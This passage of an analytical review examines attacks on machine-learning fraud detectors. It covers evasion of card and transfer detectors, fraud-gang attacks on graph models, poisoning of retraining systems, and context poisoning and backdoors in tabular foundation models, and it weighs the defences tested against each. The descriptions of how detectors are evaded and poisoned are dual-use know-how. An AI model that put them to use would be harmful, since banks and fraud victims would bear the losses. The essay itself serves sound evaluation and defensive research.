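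Malware gives an attacker much more information. Carminati and colleagues assume that the attacker can see one month of the victim's transfers, an average of 18 in their data, and make transfers in the victim's name. This access is plausible because the two banking trojans they mention, Zeus and Citadel, are real malware that steals bank details. Their attacker also needs other customers' transactions to train a substitute model, and they concede that these are very difficult to get. Carminati, Polino and colleagues had earlier built a tool that disguised frauds as the victim's normal payments, and tested it on data from a large Italian bank (*Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, 2018). Such tests show what an attacker could do with this access, but they don't measure how many criminals have it.

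Paladini, Monti and colleagues explain in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* how the same access allows poisoning. If the bank misses a fraud and retrains its model on it as a legitimate transfer, the new model may accept larger frauds from the same account. The attacker never edits the labels directly, and has to stop once the bank flags a transfer and freezes the account. Knowing how often the bank retrains helps the attacker plan these steps.

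This attack depends on the victim not reporting the fraud. Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank protects a customer only after the detector flags a fraud, because staff usually review only flagged transfers. But customers can notice missing money and report it themselves. If the delays measured for cards applied here, a bank that retrained every two weeks would find many of the frauds before the model was trained on them. Leaving the most recent ten days out of the training data would exclude more of these frauds, but would slow the model's response to new fraud. An evaluator should therefore include the chance that a victim reports each fraud before the next retraining.

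A group that owns its accounts avoids this problem, because no customer will dispute the payments. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues doubt that even many fraudsters working together could make enough payments to affect a large bank's model, though they note that retraining on recent data could give those payments more influence. Their doubt applies best to the model as a whole, because an attacker may need far fewer payments to change decisions about one small shop or a rare type of fraud, as earlier sections showed.

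The insider mostly represents the worst case. Carminati and colleagues give the example of an intern who has collected all the information about the detector, and Paladini and colleagues consider full knowledge hardly achievable in practice. Full knowledge also doesn't let an insider change the training data, so an evaluator should test an insider who can read the system separately from one who can edit it.

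*FraudBench* models its borrower by assuming which parts of an application people can misstate. The loan data record who failed to repay, not who lied, and an honest borrower can default after losing a job. The data can be used to test whether false statements could change a decision, but not to estimate how common such lies are.

Bank experts helped shape some of these threat models. Carminati and colleagues' main data contained no frauds, so they worked with experts to create artificial ones based on typical attacks. Loss figures are less useful because they don't show what the criminals knew or how they behaved. The figures also differ between papers. Zeng and colleagues put global losses from card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024, while *FAA Framework* puts losses from credit card fraud at more than $12.5 billion in the same year.

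## How well do attacks on fraud detectors work, and what stops them?

Published attacks on fraud detectors succeed anywhere from almost never to almost always. Much of the difference comes from which features the researchers let the attacker change, and by how much. The type of model and the attacker's access to data also matter.

### Attacks on bank transfers

Carminati and colleagues ran some of the most realistic tests, using several detectors and two datasets from real banks. Their attacker trains a substitute model on other transactions and uses it to choose the amount and time of each fraudulent transfer. The detector then computes its features from those transfers. Between 60% and 100% of the frauds went undetected, depending on the detector.

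Knowing more about the detector hardly helped the attacker unless they knew everything about it. Lunghi and colleagues point out that the attacker can train the substitute model on old data, or data from another institution, if the patterns are similar enough. A bank therefore gains little by hiding its model's design from this attacker, and probably gains more by keeping transaction data from criminals. The success rates are for an attacker with malware on the victim's device, which few card thieves have.

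*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) adapted attacks designed for images to fraud records, in which some fields cannot be edited. Keeping those fields fixed does not ensure that the remaining ones are consistent with one another.

### Learning from accepted and declined payments

FRAUD-RLA needs no malware and no transaction data. For each stolen card, a small neural network takes the features the fraudster knows and outputs an average and a spread for each feature the fraudster controls, along with an estimate of how those features should vary together. FRAUD-RLA draws a payment from this distribution, submits it, and receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts the network to make successful kinds of payment more likely.

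Lunghi and colleagues compared this with mimicry, in which the attacker fits a distribution to genuine payments and draws from it without learning from the results. They targeted a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule against extreme values. The table shows average success rates on simulated card payments.

| Features the fraudster controls | Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry attack |
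|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| All | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Only the payment's own, with histories unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Only the payment's own, with histories unknown | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The last two rows come closest to a card thief's situation. On ordinary data, the forest missed 18% of frauds and the network 19%. The attack raised the forest's miss rate only to 28%, but it got nearly every payment past the network. At an 80% success rate, a thief would have about 60 cards blocked in the first 300 attempts against the network, compared with about 2,900 in 4,000 attempts against the forest.

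The forest resisted FRAUD-RLA, although tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool in tests on handwritten digits. Those tests looked for the smallest change that works, while FRAUD-RLA can make changes of almost any size. A forest may be easy to fool with small changes to all its features but hard to evade if the payment history, which the thief can't alter, keeps the fraud score high. The network seems to have relied more on features that the thief controls.

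The same pattern appeared in real card payments from 2013. With half the features fixed and another quarter unknown, FRAUD-RLA had a 69% success rate against the forest over 4,000 attempts and 96% against the network. Mimicry's success rates were 35% against the forest and 28% against the network. The features came from PCA, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones the attacker could control.

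Lunghi and colleagues also trained and tested on data with equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. On the simulated data, the forest's precision of 95% and recall of 82% imply that it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At that rate, a bank with a million genuine payments a day would get more than 40,000 false alarms a day. To reduce them, it would have to raise the threshold for flagging a payment, which would let more frauds through with or without an attack.

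### Do attacks carry over to other models?

*Foe for Fraud* tested whether frauds disguised to evade one model also evade another, using the same card payments from 2013. The attacker had full knowledge of a logistic regression and changed every feature by up to 2.2 in the direction that lowers the fraud score. The regression's recall fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 frauds that evaded it, 34 also evaded a random forest.

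The 56% recall probably makes the logistic regression look more robust than it is. The model's score before conversion to a probability is a weighted sum of the features, so changing each feature by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A large enough ε must therefore get every fraud past the model, yet recall stayed at 56% however large ε was. Because a linear model's score keeps falling as ε grows, the plateau can't be explained by large changes moving records too far from the original data, as *Foe for Fraud* suggests may happen. Something else must have limited the attack, perhaps a cap on feature values in the software.

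The transfer result is weak evidence too, because 2.2 is a large change for these features and the paper doesn't compare the attack with random changes of the same size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison for network traffic. At the largest budget, an attack on XGBoost reversed 64.7% of correct decisions on one dataset, while random noise reversed 26.1%. On another dataset, with a different model, the attack succeeded only 0.6 percentage points more often than noise. Without this comparison, readers can't tell how much of the 34 out of 36 came from the attack's design rather than the size of the changes.

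### Attacks by groups of accounts

All these attacks disguise one payment at a time. A detector based on a graph neural network also uses connections between accounts, such as a shared device or merchant, and computes each account's score partly from its neighbours. A gang can therefore try to lower the scores of its fraudulent accounts by connecting them to new, harmless-looking ones.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) presents one such attack, MonTi. Earlier methods added the new accounts one after another or gave each the same number of connections, and many protected only one target. MonTi adds all the accounts at once and divides the connections among them as needed. With five accounts and 20 connections, it could give one account 12 connections and the others two each. It also chooses the accounts' features and connections at the same time, because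 a feature that looks normal in one part of the graph may look suspicious in another.

MonTi is a useful test of whether a detector can cope with coordinated accounts. But a real gang would have to open each account, give it a believable history and create the connections through actual payments. These requirements could rule out many of the arrangements that an algorithm finds.

### FraudBench and the effect of the rules

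FraudBench, by Zeng and colleagues, measures how much attack results depend on the way an evaluator enforces the rules for valid records. Its datasets are the 2013 card payments, online payments from the IEEE-CIS competition, Lending Club loans, and Sparkov's simulated card payments.

The main experiment attacks a neural network with CAPGD, a gradient attack designed for tables. CAPGD takes ten steps and can change each processed feature by up to 0.1, which for a number means a tenth of its standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues ran it under four protocols:

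- The unconstrained attack ignores the rules.
- Filtering runs the same attack and discards invalid records afterwards.
- Repair makes the record satisfy the main rules after every step. On loans, it recalculates the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term.
- Repair with a mask also freezes the features that the attacker can't change, such as entries in a credit bureau's files.

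Each cell in the table gives the network's PR-AUC under attack, followed by the number of valid records for which the attack changed the decision. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| Unconstrained | 0.105 / 3.7 | 0.075 / 0 | 0.005 / 0 |
| Filtering | 0.306 / 3.7 | 0.433 / 0 | 0.626 / 0 |
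| Repair | 0.105 / 2,071.0 | 0.079 / 93.7 | 0.440 / 17.0 |
| Repair with a mask | 0.105 / 2,832.3 | 0.412 / 4.3 | 0.501 / 13.0 |

Filtering left almost no adversarial examples on the loan data because the unconstrained attack changes the amount, interest rate and instalment separately, so the results almost never satisfy the instalment formula. On the payment data, the attack produces invalid records, such as a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard. An evaluator who used only filtering might conclude that the loan model was safe, although an attacker who followed the formula from the start could change thousands of decisions.

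The PR-AUC after filtering is even more misleading. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, none of the altered records was valid, yet the scores are exactly the same as without an attack. The calculation seems to have replaced the discarded records with the originals, so a filtered score mostly measures ordinary performance.

Filtering out invalid attacks can change which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues also ran Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. Under the unconstrained attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109) and XGBoost the lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost had the highest (0.548). Neither ranking shows which model would best resist valid attacks, because they didn't run Square Attack with the rules built in.

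### Why the mask helped on one dataset and not the other

Masking cut valid successes on IEEE-CIS from 93.7 to 4.3 but raised them on the loan data from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the features attackers can change overlap with those the model relies on. On IEEE-CIS, much of the useful information is in features that the mask treats as internal to the payment system. Borrowers can misstate details that the loan model relies on, such as income and the purpose of the loan.

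That explains why the mask didn't reduce the number of valid changed decisions on the loans, but not why it raised it. The number probably rose because the repair step fixed only the instalment formula, so without the mask the attack could still break other rules, for example by giving a borrower more open accounts than total accounts. With repair alone, only 73.2% of the changed decisions were valid. Counting the invalid ones, the attack changed about 2,830 decisions, almost the same number as with the mask. Freezing the credit file kept the altered records valid without weakening the attack.

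FraudBench counts any changed decision, so its figure of 2,832.3 includes good borrowers whom the model now rejects as well as bad loans that got through. The total is about 11% of the roughly 26,800 loans in each test. The loan model was already weak, since random scores would have given a PR-AUC of 0.20.

On IEEE-CIS, 4.3 may underestimate what a determined fraudster could achieve. A limit of a tenth of a standard deviation suits a fraudster who wants to keep the payment nearly the same, but many could choose a completely different amount. The attack also can't change a category, because the budget lets the original category fall only from 1 to 0.9 and another rise only from 0 to 0.1, and the repair step then restores the original. A mask also treats a feature as fixed even if the fraudster could change it by making more payments.

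Even so, the comparison suggests that a bank could try to make its models rely more on features attackers can't alter, if it checks how much this hurts performance when there is no attack. On IEEE-CIS, taking away the attacker's access to some features raised PR-AUC from 0.079 to 0.412. The random forest in the FRAUD-RLA experiment also did much better when the attacker couldn't alter payment histories.

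### Which defences helped?

Zeng and colleagues tested two defences for the neural network: adversarial training and input validation, which clipped any value more than three standard deviations from the mean to that limit. They also tested a mixed ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The table gives PR-AUC under attack, with repair and a mask on every dataset except the 2013 card payments, which have no rules to enforce because of the PCA.

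| Data | Undefended network | Adversarial training | Input validation | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, 2013 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training gave the best neural-network result on the three datasets with rules. The gain on the loan dataset was large and consistent across runs. The gains on IEEE-CIS (0.041) and Sparkov (0.076) were smaller but still exceeded the standard deviations across the three runs, which were at most 0.033 and 0.052. Zeng and colleagues used CAPGD both to train and to test the network, so a longer attack or a different method might be more effective against it.

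Input validation failed because an attack that moves each value by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes it past the clipping limit of three standard deviations. Clipping can also remove information from genuinely extreme payments, which may be why it made the model worse on two datasets.

On IEEE-CIS, the ensemble scores 0.030 and the undefended neural network scores 0.412, but these figures may come from different attacks, so we can't conclude that the ensemble is less robust. The ensemble's result is slightly worse than random scores would give, which is about 0.035. Zeng and colleagues call the ensemble column a cross-model comparison, not a test of a defence for the neural network, and they don't name the attack behind it. CAPGD needs gradients, which XGBoost doesn't have. Square Attack ran only without constraints or with filtering, and the ensemble scored 0.063 and 0.516 respectively,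 neither of which matches the 0.030.

The unconstrained Square Attack allows a fairer comparison because all three models faced the same method and budget. The ensemble's PR-AUC lay between those of XGBoost and the neural network on all four datasets. On Sparkov, for example, XGBoost scored 0.109, the ensemble 0.074 and the network 0.003. Averaging would protect a bank from relying on the worst model, but a bank that knew which model was best would have done better using it alone.

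XGBoost's results on the 2013 card payments have a similar problem. Its PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only a model's decisions. Square Attack could change each feature by up to 0.1, but Zeng and colleagues give no budget for HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump normally starts from a record the model already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original, so without a distance limit it can succeed with a very large change.

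The gap could therefore reflect a better attack, a larger budget or both. The two attacks gave XGBoost similar scores on IEEE-CIS and the loans, although HopSkipJump ran only twice on IEEE-CIS and once on the loans. Against tree ensembles on network traffic, HopSkipJump also did far better than another black-box attack, so the 0.774 is not good evidence of robustness. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by reporting how far each HopSkipJump record lies from its original and counting only those within 0.1.

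### Poisoning a detector that retrains

Paladini and colleagues tested a poisoning attack in which frauds that the detector misses enter its training data labeled as legitimate transfers. They used two real bank datasets, several detectors, and attackers who differed in knowledge and strategy. The attack worked even when the attacker knew very little about the detector. This is plausible because the attacker doesn't need to calculate how retraining will change the detector.

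Their defence trains the model to recognise evasive transfers before an attack happens. It reduced the money stolen by up to 100%. Money stolen is a good measure because a defence could block many small transfers and still miss a large one. But 100% is the best result, which is weak evidence of typical performance. The defence also depends on predicting what evasive transfers will look like, so it needs testing against an attacker who knows how the bank generated its examples.

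These results are consistent with Lunghi and colleagues' doubts about poisoning a large bank's model, because Paladini's attacker only adds transfers to a victim's own history, where a few may matter.

### Poisoning models that don't retrain

Tabular foundation models let an attacker's false records affect predictions sooner. Developers train such a model once, mostly on artificial tables. A user then gives it a new record and a set of labelled records, called the context, and the model predicts the new record's label without further training. If a bank takes the context straight from a live table, a false record added to that table can affect the next decision.

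In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested the simplest attack of this kind on 30 datasets. The attacker replaces one record in the model's context with a mislabelled copy of the record the model is about to classify. The contexts held up to 2,400 records. Alparslan also trained three ordinary models on the same poisoned data.

| Model | Correct predictions reversed by one copy |
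|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 65% |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 53% |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

Three copies with the wrong label reversed 97% of TabPFN's predictions and 94% of TabICL's. Copies with the right label reversed almost none, so the wrong label caused the reversals. Performance on other records hardly changed, so a bank that monitored only overall accuracy would miss the attack.

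The forest probably failed because bagging includes the copy in the training data of about 63% of its trees. If the trees grow until they fit their training data, a common default, nearly every tree trained on the copy predicts its false label, and those trees are usually enough to decide the vote. Logistic regression resisted the attack because one record barely changes its weights, but it was also the least accurate model on clean data.

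TabPFN's predictions are a weighted vote among the records in the context. When one copy of the target with the wrong label reversed a prediction, it received 31% of the weight on average, too little to decide the vote alone. But it also raised the weight of genuine records with that label from 11% to 45%, giving the label a clear majority. TabICL instead turns each record into a list of numbers, and the copy moved the target's numbers towards those of the wrong class.

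On the 2013 card payments, one of the datasets, a single copy reversed 55% of TabICL's correct predictions and 63% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed them all. But only five of the 30 target payments were frauds, so most of these reversals were false alarms on legitimate payments.

The attacker must know the record in advance and be able to write to the table. An employee who records past loan decisions and then applies for a loan could do both. A card thief would find it harder, because each payment changes the counts and totals recorded with the next one, so two payments are rarely exact copies. Alparslan didn't test near-copies, which would be more relevant to payments.

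Checking the context for duplicates of each new record catches every exact copy but would miss near-copies. The check raised alarms on 2% of clean records on average. Alparslan also recommends restricting who can write to the table and keeping a log of the context behind each prediction, because an attacker could delete the false record afterwards. A bank could reduce the risk further by freezing a checked context and using it for many predictions, though the model would then be slower to learn about new fraud.

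Nassiri and colleagues placed a backdoor in the context instead. They gave a few records an extreme value in certain features and labelled them harmless, then added the same values to malicious records at test time. With ten poisoned records among 2,000, TabPFN classified 95.9% of these malicious records as harmless on one dataset, and TabICL 99.7%. XGBoost classified none as harmless, but the researchers had trained it on clean data, so they did not test whether it resists poisoning.

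The harm depends heavily on what the attacker can write to the context. Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose which genuine, correctly labelled records went into the context, favouring those closest to the opposite class. This did no consistent harm, even when the chosen records made up 20% of the context. However, they tried only one way of choosing records, and all these tests used network traffic that the models already classified almost perfectly. Fraud data are harder to classify, so the results could differ there.

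### How far can public data stand for a bank?

*Foe for Fraud*, FRAUD-RLA, FraudBench and Alparslan's study all use the same dataset of card payments, made over two days in September 2013, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate datasets would be. The dataset contains 492 frauds among 284,807 payments. FraudBench uses a tenth of the payments and tests on a fifth of those, which leaves about ten frauds per test. Having so few frauds helps explain why the undefended network's PR-AUC under attack varied widely between runs, with a mean of 0.598 and a standard deviation of 0.262.

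Researchers can use these data to find errors in an attack or to compare models under the same numerical changes. They can't use them to estimate how many real thieves would succeed, because the features are PCA components. IEEE-CIS has more features and some readable fields, but many others are opaque, so choosing a mask involves guesswork.

Simulated payments solve one of these problems because the meaning of every feature is known, so an evaluator can alter a payment and recompute the customer's and merchant's histories. But the designer of the simulator decides what fraud looks like and how customers behave. In the simulator that Lunghi and colleagues used, independent processes create the customers and the merchants' terminals, so knowing the fixed features didn't help FRAUD-RLA, although it did seem to help on the 2013 payments. A real thief might learn something from a card's type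 or country that the simulation leaves out.

None of these public tests includes a bank's full system, with its rules, investigators, delayed labels and retraining. FraudBench splits its records without regard to time, so a detector can be trained on records later than those it is tested on. The studies on private bank data come closer to a full system, and the attacks' high success rates in them are the best reason to take these attacks seriously. But other researchers can't easily check those studies, and the frauds in Carminati's main dataset were artificial.
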